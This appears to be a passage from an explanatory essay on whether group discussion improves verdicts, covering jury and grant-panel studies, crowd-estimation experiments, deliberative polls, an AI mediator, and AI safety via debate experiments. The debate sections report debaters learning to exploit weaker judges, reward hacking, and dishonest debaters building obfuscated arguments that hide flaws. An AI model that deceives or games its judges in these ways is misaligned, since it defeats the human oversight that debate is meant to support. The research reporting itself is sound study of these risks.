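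On the rating scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, so juries became harsher on serious misconduct and more lenient on minor misconduct. Dollar awards may have shifted differently partly because they have a floor at zero and no ceiling, which leaves far more room to move up than down. The paper's draft reports that discussion made large dollar awards larger and small ones smaller, but the abstract of the published article reports only the upward shift. The rise in large awards is therefore a safer finding to rely on than any claim about small ones.

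Discussion also made dollar awards less predictable, meaning that one jury's award was a worse guide to what another jury would award in the same case. An earlier study by the same three researchers suggests why. They asked 899 people in Austin, Texas, to judge personal injury cases. Some rated their outrage from 0 to 6, some rated how much they wanted to punish the defendant on the same scale, and some chose an award in dollars. The researchers then drew random groups of twelve and took each group's median, without any discussion. One group's median predicted another's well on the rating scales but very poorly in dollars.

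So people largely agreed about how bad the conduct was but disagreed about how to turn that into money. Schkade and colleagues compare this with experiments on loudness. When people can use any numbers they like to rate how loud a tone is, their ratings vary enormously, but they vary less if the experimenter first plays a reference tone and gives it a number. Jurors setting punitive damages have no comparable reference.

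Discussion probably gave the members of each jury a shared standard for setting awards, but each jury invents its own. Suppose a second jury hears the heater case, and its members' private median is also $150,000. One member remembers a similar case that ended in an award of $5 million, and the jury settles on $3 million. That is six times the first jury's verdict, although the two juries agree about the company and began with the same median. In the draft, Schkade and colleagues suggest asking juries only for a rating, which could then be used to set a dollar award. Exxon paid for the research while it was appealing against a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers say that the conclusions are their own, but a defendant in that position would welcome the finding that juries are erratic.

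### Group polarisation

The pattern on the rating scale is an example of group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Schkade and colleagues give the example of people who moderately favour gun control and favour it more strongly after talking to one another. The name is slightly misleading because the members of one group usually end up closer together, though different groups move apart if they start out leaning in different directions.

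Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans. One is that a group leaning towards a harsh verdict has more arguments for harshness than against it, so most of the new arguments each member hears favour harshness. The other is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust so as not to seem lukewarm. In a 1978 experiment by David Myers, people shifted in a similar way after learning what others thought, without any discussion, which suggests that arguments are not the only cause.

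A shift of this kind may be reasonable. Suppose six people each start with even odds on whether the heater company was reckless, and each has seen a different document that is twice as likely to exist if the company was reckless. Alone, each gives a probability of 0.67. When they pool their documents, the odds double six times to 64 to 1, so each should move to 0.98. But if all six had read the same document, the right answer after discussion would still be 0.67, and a group that ended at 0.98 would have counted the document six times. Jurors who have all heard the same case are closer to the second situation, although each may have noticed different things in it.

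Polarisation needs a shared leaning to amplify, so it is most likely when like-minded people supply their own arguments and no member can prove the others wrong. Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie later found the effect in political discussion. They had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal on all three issues and the conservative groups more conservative. Disagreement shrank within the groups but grew between the two cities.

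### Grant panels

Scientists who review grant applications, unlike jurors, are experts judging work in their own field. They also have written criteria. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, set up four panels to imitate those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the NIH and gave the panels overlapping sets drawn from the same 25 cancer research applications, with the applicants' names changed. Most participants who answered a questionnaire afterwards said the meeting was very similar or identical to a real one.

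Three reviewers from the panel read each application in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed only the applications with preliminary scores in roughly the top half, for about fifteen minutes each. At the end of each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored privately.

Discussion made members of a panel agree much more. The average Krippendorff's alpha within panels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.09 for preliminary scores to 0.55 for the three reviewers' final scores and 0.67 for whole panels. The last increase is partly due to a rule that members who have not reviewed an application should score within the range the three reviewers have just announced, or declare that they are going outside it. Part of the panel's agreement would therefore appear even if the discussion had persuaded nobody.

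Discussion did not bring the four panels closer to one another, although Pier and colleagues had predicted that it would. The application they call Amsel received averages of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 from its reviewers on three panels before discussion, and 4.7, 3.0 and 2.0 afterwards. The differences between panels had quadrupled, and on the NIH's 10-to-90 scale for final panel scores, Amsel got 50 from one panel and about 21 from another.

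Discussion had little effect on agreement between panels, as measured by alpha. Among the applications that panels discussed, alpha was about zero (−0.01) before discussion, and afterward it was 0.10 for the reviewers' final scores and −0.05 for whole panels. Alpha before discussion was 0.23 across all the applications, but that figure isn't comparable with the later ones, which cover only the discussed applications.

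A second measure compares the same applications in the same panels before and after discussion. Twelve applications were discussed in at least two panels, and the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, a borderline significant result (p = 0.051). Selection may have inflated this increase too, because a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well. That kept the preliminary averages close together but didn't constrain the final scores in the same way. The safest reading is that discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them.

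The videotapes show how panels can reach different scores for the same application. In one meeting, the three reviewers of the Molloy application each announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the concerns raised were serious and that "four is a very high score". One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two followed at once. They had accepted the chair's view of what a 4 meant, though he had said nothing new about the science. Molloy finished with a 50. It finished with a 30 in the only other panel to discuss it, where the reviewers had started from the same average of 3.0.

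Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges in which reviewers explained or challenged scores in this way. Panels with more challenges changed their scores more, but a correlation across only four panels is weak evidence that the challenges caused the changes. The researchers suggest that every panel in a speciality could score the same few standard applications, which would give reviewers a shared benchmark for the others that jurors lack.

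Their applications were unusually hard to tell apart. The NIH had funded 16 of the 25 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision, so there were no hopeless applications that everyone could agree to reject. Agreement would probably be higher across the full range of applications, just as participants in the kidney study wavered less over easy pairs. A companion analysis, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

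Research on real panels supports the finding that discussion increases agreement within a panel. *NIH peer review*, an analysis of actual NIH scores, reports considerably less variation among the assigned reviewers after discussion than before. There is less evidence on whether panels agree with one another. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 medical research applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

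Discussion may also matter less than the time spent on it suggests. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10% to 13% of cases. Even that figure lacks a baseline, because some proposals near the funding line would cross it if the same reviewers scored them again a week later without further discussion.

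Reviewers sometimes agree before they deliberate. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* covers a large set of proposals to a European Union research programme. About three experts assessed each proposal independently, then met to agree on a score. Their independent assessments were already close to one another and to the final score, so the meetings had little disagreement to remove. This may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal scores between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores will be close even if they rank the proposals in quite different orders.

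### Groups that get closer to the truth

Researchers can test whether discussion improves answers by using questions with known answers, which grant scoring lacks. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, put eight such questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower, to an audience of 5,180 people at a public event. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

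Averaging many independent guesses reduces error because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Navajas and colleagues compared this method with averaging group answers, using the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. Answers from one or two groups were no more accurate than the average guess of the same number of people working separately, so the advantage came from combining the answers of several discussions.

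Groups never discussed four of the questions, which serve as a baseline. When people answered these four a second time, the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3%. On the discussed questions it fell much more, and each person's own error fell by 31% on average. Answering a second time therefore explains little of the improvement.

As in the grant panels that Pier and colleagues studied, members of a group moved closer together and the groups moved further apart. But here the groups' answers improved on the whole. An invented example shows how this can happen. The Eiffel Tower is about 325 metres high. Suppose five groups have average guesses of 190, 210, 220, 230 and 250 metres before discussion, and 240, 280, 310, 370 and 430 afterwards. The gap between the lowest and highest group has grown from 60 metres to 190, but the average of the five has risen from 220 to 326, close to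 the true height. This is because all five groups guessed too low before discussion, but afterwards some were too low and others too high, so their errors largely cancelled out in the average.

Growing disagreement between groups is therefore not a sign that discussion has made verdicts worse, but it does make relying on one group risky. The organisers of the Eiffel Tower experiment could average their groups' answers, but a grant applicant is normally judged by a single panel, so differences between panels affect the outcome in full.

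How the groups used their minute also matters. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple ways of combining the members' first guesses, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident members, and the real groups beat all seven. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement, and they rated averaging much lower. People's reports about their own reasoning are not always reliable, and the researchers had no record of what the audience had said.

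Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, used written chats instead, so that they could read the discussions. In their first study, 125 groups of four repeated the procedure, and the groups' answers had about 40% less error than the averages of their members' first guesses. Trained raters then judged whether each group had mostly combined its members' numbers or had worked out a new answer from parts. For example, a group working from parts might say that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building and that a storey is about 3.5 metres, which gives 350 metres.

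Groups that broke the problem into parts were more accurate, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.20 with error). Their members' first guesses had been no better than anyone else's, which counts against the idea that they were simply cleverer people. To test whether the method caused the difference, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran a second study in which they randomly assigned 60 groups to watch a short video on either breaking the problem into parts or combining their guesses. The groups that learned to break the problem into parts had lower error. In a third study, this method helped groups but not individuals working alone.

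Discussion can also help when a question has one provable answer. DeliData, a collection of 500 online group conversations compiled by Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos, uses a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people overlook the 7, and many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule.

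In 64% of the conversations, the group found a better solution than its members had found alone. In 43.8% of the groups that ended with the right answer, nobody had solved the puzzle alone, so the members did more than adopt an answer one of them already had. Some might have solved it alone on a second try, as people did on the bat-and-ball problem in Lawson and colleagues' pilot. But groups working on this puzzle have an advantage over a jury setting damages, because a member who sees why the 7 matters can explain it in one sentence and the others can check the explanation.

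### Deliberative polls

Most political questions have no provable answer, and the Colorado groups show what can happen when like-minded people discuss them. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it were better informed and had time to talk. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the survey again in private, without having to reach a group verdict.

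America in One Room, held in Texas in September 2019, brought together more than 500 registered US voters for a long weekend on five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions at the same times without attending, to show how much opinions would have changed anyway. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants' policy views moved closer together across party lines and that participants became much less hostile to supporters of the other party. These large changes ran in the opposite direction to those in Colorado.

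About a year later, the organisers surveyed both groups again. The participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they voted in 2020. Fishkin and colleagues argued that the weekend had led participants to follow politics more closely, and that this engagement had lasted. A participant could still follow the news more closely after returning to her old view of immigration. The result is good evidence that a weekend of deliberation can have effects a year later, but weaker evidence that the opinions people reached that weekend were settled.

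Verdicts that converge across party lines can still be wrong. If the briefing materials left out a good argument, every group would miss it, and their agreement would reflect the omission. Organisers try to prevent this by having people from opposing sides review the materials. A stricter check would be to run two polls on the same proposals, with briefings written by different committees, and see whether the results match.

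### An AI system as the mediator

Trained moderators are expensive, which limits how many people can take part. Tessler and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether an AI system could do similar work. Each member of a small group wrote a private opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the draft predicted to have the most support, members wrote criticisms of it, and the system produced a revised statement. The members never spoke to one another.

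More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often changed their views during the process, and groups moved towards a shared position. The statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a sample chosen to represent the UK population and found the same main results.

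A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, though notable for a system that could serve any number of groups at once. It is less clear what the agreement means. The system selects statements by predicted approval, and people can approve of a statement because it avoids whatever they disagree about. The participants' ratings for informativeness are evidence against that explanation, but only to the extent that people can notice what a statement leaves out. The experiment also had no independent standard to check the groups' judgments against, unlike the Eiffel Tower question, so it can show that groups converged and were content with the result, but not that they judged better.

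A mediator may also steer a group without anybody noticing. If two versions of the system were trained on different data and led similar groups to different positions on the same question, that would be an unusual kind of path dependence, because the members' opinions would not explain the difference. This would be easy to test by giving both versions the opinions that members write at the start.

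### When discussion improves verdicts

The groups that reliably improved had questions with checkable answers. It helps when members can test one another's reasoning during the discussion, as they can with the four cards or a sum of storeys. An answer that experimenters can look up later isn't enough. A group arguing over $100,000 or $300,000 has no such test, so confidence, status and the supply of easy arguments count for more. Group size and expertise seem to matter less than whether members can test the reasoning. The grant reviewers were all specialists, yet their panels still could not agree with one another.

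Averaging several groups' verdicts removes differences that go in both directions, as in the Eiffel Tower example, but not drift that all the groups share. If the members' median is right but every jury tends to award three times that amount, the average of a hundred juries will still be three times too high. It will also look more trustworthy, because an average of a hundred verdicts is very stable. Averaging would have made Pier and colleagues' panel scores much steadier, but it wouldn't have corrected for anything that all four panels overlooked.

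On questions without a checkable answer, balanced information and moderation probably explain why the Colorado groups and America in One Room had different results. Balanced briefings weaken polarisation by giving a group arguments its members would not have produced, and a moderator can stop a few confident people from doing all the talking. But the participants in America in One Room also met people from the other party, spent a whole weekend on the issues and answered privately at the end, so comparing the two events can't show how much each difference mattered.

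Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' second study is a better model, because they changed only the instructions and randomly assigned groups to them. An experimenter could do the same for political discussion by giving some groups a moderator, some a balanced briefing, some both and some neither, then surveying everyone again after a year. Each combination would need many groups, because members influence each other and a group of ten therefore counts as closer to one observation than to ten. A similar design would work for newer forms of help, such as an AI mediator or an AI debate that people hear before discussing a question among themselves.

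A funder such as the NIH could get some evidence much sooner by sending a few dozen applications a year to two panels instead of one and comparing the final scores. The comparison would show how much an applicant's result depends on which panel reads the application. Repeating it after introducing Pier and colleagues' standard applications would show whether a shared benchmark brings the panels' scores closer together.

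## Experiments in which judges hear opposing AI arguments

A jury may never hear the best argument against its verdict because none of its members thinks of it. AI debate is meant to bring out such arguments by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so each has a reason to point out whatever the other leaves out.

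### How a debate is supposed to settle

In Irving and colleagues' example, a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge sides with Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska the better choice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge goes back to Bali.

The verdict has reversed twice in four statements and could keep reversing. Irving and colleagues propose continuing the debate after the judge feels sure, since the judge felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. The debate ends when the losing side doesn't believe that another statement would change the judge's mind.

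Debates can be short because each side has to stick to one line of argument. If Alice has argued for Alaska and answers the case for Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and she loses. The judge therefore hears only one path through all the possible arguments and replies. If both sides made their best available move at each point, the result of that path is evidence about the paths the judge didn't hear. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching professionals play Go, who can't tell which moves were good but can count the score at the end.

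One of their mathematical examples shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,962 in the upper half, where there are really 36,960. Bob, her opponent, picks the upper half, and Alice must divide that range in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, debates can settle every question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. A judge of the same ability who hears only one side can settle only questions whose answers have a short, checkable proof, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

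Judging arguments in ordinary language is less exact than checking a prime. For such arguments, the debate proposal from Irving and colleagues assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they describe as an empirical matter. If the assumption holds, each further exchange should favour the truthful side and move judges towards the right answer, whichever answer they first preferred. To test this, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's verdict after every statement. If late statements still swing the verdict back and forth, the procedure isn't working.

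They also worry about judges who already believe something false. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that the judge rejects. Taking a majority vote of several judges or training people to judge debates might help.

### Why a hidden text mattered

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first experiments with human judges, which gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long passage. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge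 can ask questions. It stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where the rater hears arguments only from the system that wrote the answer.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again with a hidden passage. Their non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

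When the judge can't read the passage under debate, the truthful debater has an advantage that has little to do with argument. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship back, and one sentence in the story says that the fuel had run out. The truthful debater can quote that sentence, and the software confirms that the quotation is genuine, while the liar has no such sentence to quote. The judge, who before could only guess, now has the decisive evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from retrieving evidence.

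A debater can still help by supplying missing evidence, for example by quoting the clause about written notice to the landlord to a judge who has never read the housing statute. But a debate of this kind should be settled once the relevant sentences have been quoted, and we can learn little from it about whether a judge who already has all the evidence would reason better after hearing both sides.

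### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

The early studies also chose questions on which judges had no stake. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 68 people with firm opinions about COVID-19, half of whom held mainstream scientific views and half sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. The researchers selected 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles and labelled true or false.

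Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the judges gave a verdict before and after each one.

| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
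| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues' main figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Debate led by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, though the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

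The two groups were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so scepticism about the pandemic in general didn't make people much worse at judging particular claims. After debate, their accuracy still differed by about two points. The groups could still have disagreed about many individual claims, since two groups that are each right 70% of the time might give the same verdict on as few as 40% of claims if they were wrong about different ones.

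In the consultancy sessions, judges heard from a single consultant. When the consultant argued for the truth against a judge who had been wrong, 75% of judges switched to the right answer. When it argued for a falsehood against a judge who had been right, 51% gave up the right answer. Judges therefore resisted false arguments somewhat better than true ones. But because most first verdicts were right, the consultant wrongly opposed the judge in 140 sessions and rightly in only 83, and slightly more judgments changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The same consultant would do more harm to judges whose first verdicts were more often right.

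### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used questions on which most people have only weak opinions. They chose ten technical developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then gave up because they weren't viable.

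Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the supersonic debate, the truthful side cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The 507 participants across five experiments were not experts. Each chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. Because they saw only one debate each, they couldn't learn from earlier ones which kinds of argument to trust.

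Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Of the 80 in the consultancy experiment, 41 (51.3%) were right before and 39 (48.8%) afterwards. These totals don't show how many people changed their minds, but that can be calculated from the percentages the two studies published.

| Claims | Procedure | Verdicts | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
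|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 448 | 74 | 43 |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 448 | 79 | 85 |
| New technology | Debate | 92 | 19 | 4 |
| New technology | Consultancy | 80 | 16 | 18 |

In both studies, consultancy changed more verdicts than debate did, 37% compared with 26% in the first and 43% compared with 25% in the second. Consultants moved judges towards and away from the truth about equally often, while judges who heard both sides mostly moved towards it when they changed their minds.

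Neither study had a group that answered twice without hearing any argument, so nobody knows how often people would have changed their answers to these questions anyway. This matters most for the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, and people in the other experiments started at about that level. The debate group happened to start well below it, so their second answers would probably have improved somewhat even if they had read nothing. Of the 23 people who changed their answers, 19 moved to the right one. If 23 people in this group had changed at random, about 13 or 14 would have done so, because more of the group was wrong to begin with. Chance alone would produce a split as favourable as the actual one less than 2% of the time, so debate probably helped, but by less than 16 points.

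Adding two more of Carro and colleagues' experiments, whose participants also read a debate alone before discussing it, gives a better estimate. Among all 324 people in the three experiments, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Debate moved 58 people from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Since about half the group started out right, random switching would have moved about as many people in each direction. The gain differed a lot between the experiments, at 16, 11 and 4 percentage points.

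About 35% of the people who were wrong corrected themselves, and about 16% of those who were right switched to the wrong answer. If each further debate on the same claim had the same effect, accuracy would rise to about 64% after the second debate and level off near 69% after many. Nobody has run that experiment. People who aren't persuaded by one good argument may not be persuaded by the next, in which case verdicts would stop changing sooner and some would remain wrong.

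Before reading anything, participants had also said which of two general statements about the topic they believed, for example that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one had. In the main debate experiment, those who believed the false statement went from 9 right out of 45 to 20, and those who believed the true one went from 29 out of 47 to 33. The gap between the groups narrowed from 42 percentage points to 26, a partial convergence, but the misinformed group was still right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues note that neither group's change is statistically significant by itself, and that people who start low have more room to improve.

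Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related claims. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Of these, 58.4% were right, with a margin of error from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that people applied what they had learned to the new claim, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

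The false statements may have been unusually easy to refute. Many of them implied that a well-documented thing did not exist, so the truthful side could often just name an example, as it did with Concorde. A false claim about how to weigh two real studies against each other would leave the side defending it many more plausible replies. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

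### Discussion after the debate

In Carro and colleagues' discussion experiment, 127 people gave a verdict, read a debate alone and gave a second verdict. They then discussed it online for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, and each gave a third verdict in private. Accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. The rise after the debate was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118).

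The debate changed 28 people's verdicts, 21 of them to the right answer. The discussion changed only 13, six to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Fewer people changed their verdicts at the second step, as one would expect if verdicts were settling. But more than a third of participants were wrong at the end, so many had settled on a false statement. Discussion had greatly improved answers in Navajas and colleagues' groups, whose members could pool different knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Here everyone in a group had just read the same few hundred words, and few would have known anything to add.

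Discussion raised people's average confidence from 66 to 71, on a scale from 0 to 100, while their accuracy stayed the same. Consultancy raised confidence more, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. In both cases, growing confidence did not mean that verdicts were getting closer to the truth. After a debate, though, more confident people were right more often. Those who put their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who had read a debate.

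Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took each group's majority verdict, without any discussion. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Most of this follows from arithmetic, because if three people are each right 58.6% of the time and judge independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time.

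### When the judges are AI models

In the same paper, Carro and colleagues repeated the experiments with AI models as the judges, and the results below concern only those models. Because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, the researchers instructed some to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one.

In one set of panels, each panel consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters. The copies had a mixture of true and false beliefs. Each copy read the debate alone, and then the three discussed it.

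| Belief that the AI judges were told to hold | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| False | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |

The debates moved both kinds of judge further towards the belief they had been given, and discussion then moved both back past where they had started. The average over all the judges barely changed, from 51.1% at the start to 50.5% after the debates and 50.0% after discussion.

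This back-and-forth does not show that verdicts oscillate as care increases, because the two steps worked differently. In the discussion, judges met others with the opposite belief, and about 25% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Whether the minority was right made no reliable difference. When the researchers required these panels to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

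Panels that mixed different models did better. Carro and colleagues built seven-judge panels from three companies' models, gave each judge an invented personal background, and found that discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little. But the judges on these panels differed in both model and background, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

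People with a false general belief became more accurate after a debate, while copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief became less accurate. This difference may be due more to the instructions than to debate. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons, and a model may have given the first instruction priority. Some other models did become more accurate. Among copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

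Smaller models showed a simple form of path dependence, in which their accuracy depended on the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was right 83% of the time when the true side's arguments came first and 42% when they came second. Order did not affect Claude Sonnet 4 in this way.

Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI judge benefits from hearing a critic. A stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so no evidence is hidden from it. The judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and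 the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking who was right.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first objection, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On questions of this sort, an AI judge's accuracy seems to level off after one good criticism, so the long exchange in the holiday example would be unnecessary. But five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and a human judge may need the later replies to understand the first objection.

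Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters against their judges, but none of the debaters in these studies had been trained that way. According to Carro and colleagues, recent work on such training has had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A judge who usually sides with the truth when debaters are untrained may do worse once a system has learned which false arguments persuade that judge.

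### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he always knows which half of Alice's claim is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a truthful debater may not know where the opponent's error is. They ran debates between people, mostly about physics problems, and improved the rules each time they found a trick that let a dishonest debater win. The problem that remained was that a long argument can contain a fatal error that neither debater can find. The truthful debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. They report that dishonest debaters could often produce them, but give no figure for how frequently this happened.

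To the judge, such an argument looks much like a sound one. A complicated truth also takes many steps to establish, and a dishonest opponent can also insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct.

Suppose a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one fatal flaw. A judge checks 50 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A flawed argument would pass that test 95% of the time, so the judge's probability that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to about 51%. If the argument had 20 steps, finding no flaw in ten of them would raise the probability to 67%, and checking all 20 would show whether the argument is sound.

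More argument therefore need not lead to better verdicts. A careful judge of the long argument learns almost nothing from the debate and stays near the probability they started with. Two such judges who start at 90% and 10% will stay far apart after hearing the same debate, so their verdicts depend on where they started. A less careful judge may grow more confident with each step that passes and settle firmly on a false conclusion. The participants whose confidence rose in Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions suggest that such judges are common. Hearing more of the same debate would help neither kind of judge unless it covered most of the steps.

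Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted when the argument is either short enough for someone to find any flaw or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions meet neither condition. For example, an engineer who has seen many bridges may be right to be 90% sure that a particular bridge will hold. But the engineer could rarely write out an argument that would make a layperson, who has to check every step, equally sure.

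Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with a version called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims that together support it. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way. If the prover can't show where the estimates are wrong, they stand, along with the estimator's doubt about the original claim.

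An estimator that can't locate the error in the flawed 1,000-step argument can assign each step a slightly lower probability of being correct. If the prover can't locate the error either, it can't show that any single estimate is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the dishonest one uses. Under the earlier rules, the honest debater could have to solve a problem that no feasible computer could solve.

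The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Long chains of reasoning often aren't stable. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to be true, its probability is about 90% when each step has a probability of 99.9%, but about 37% when each has a probability of 99%. An estimator could therefore defeat a sound argument by lowering each step's probability by less than one percentage point, and the prover couldn't point to any single estimate that was clearly wrong. The same change would barely affect a conclusion that holds as long as 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence are sound.

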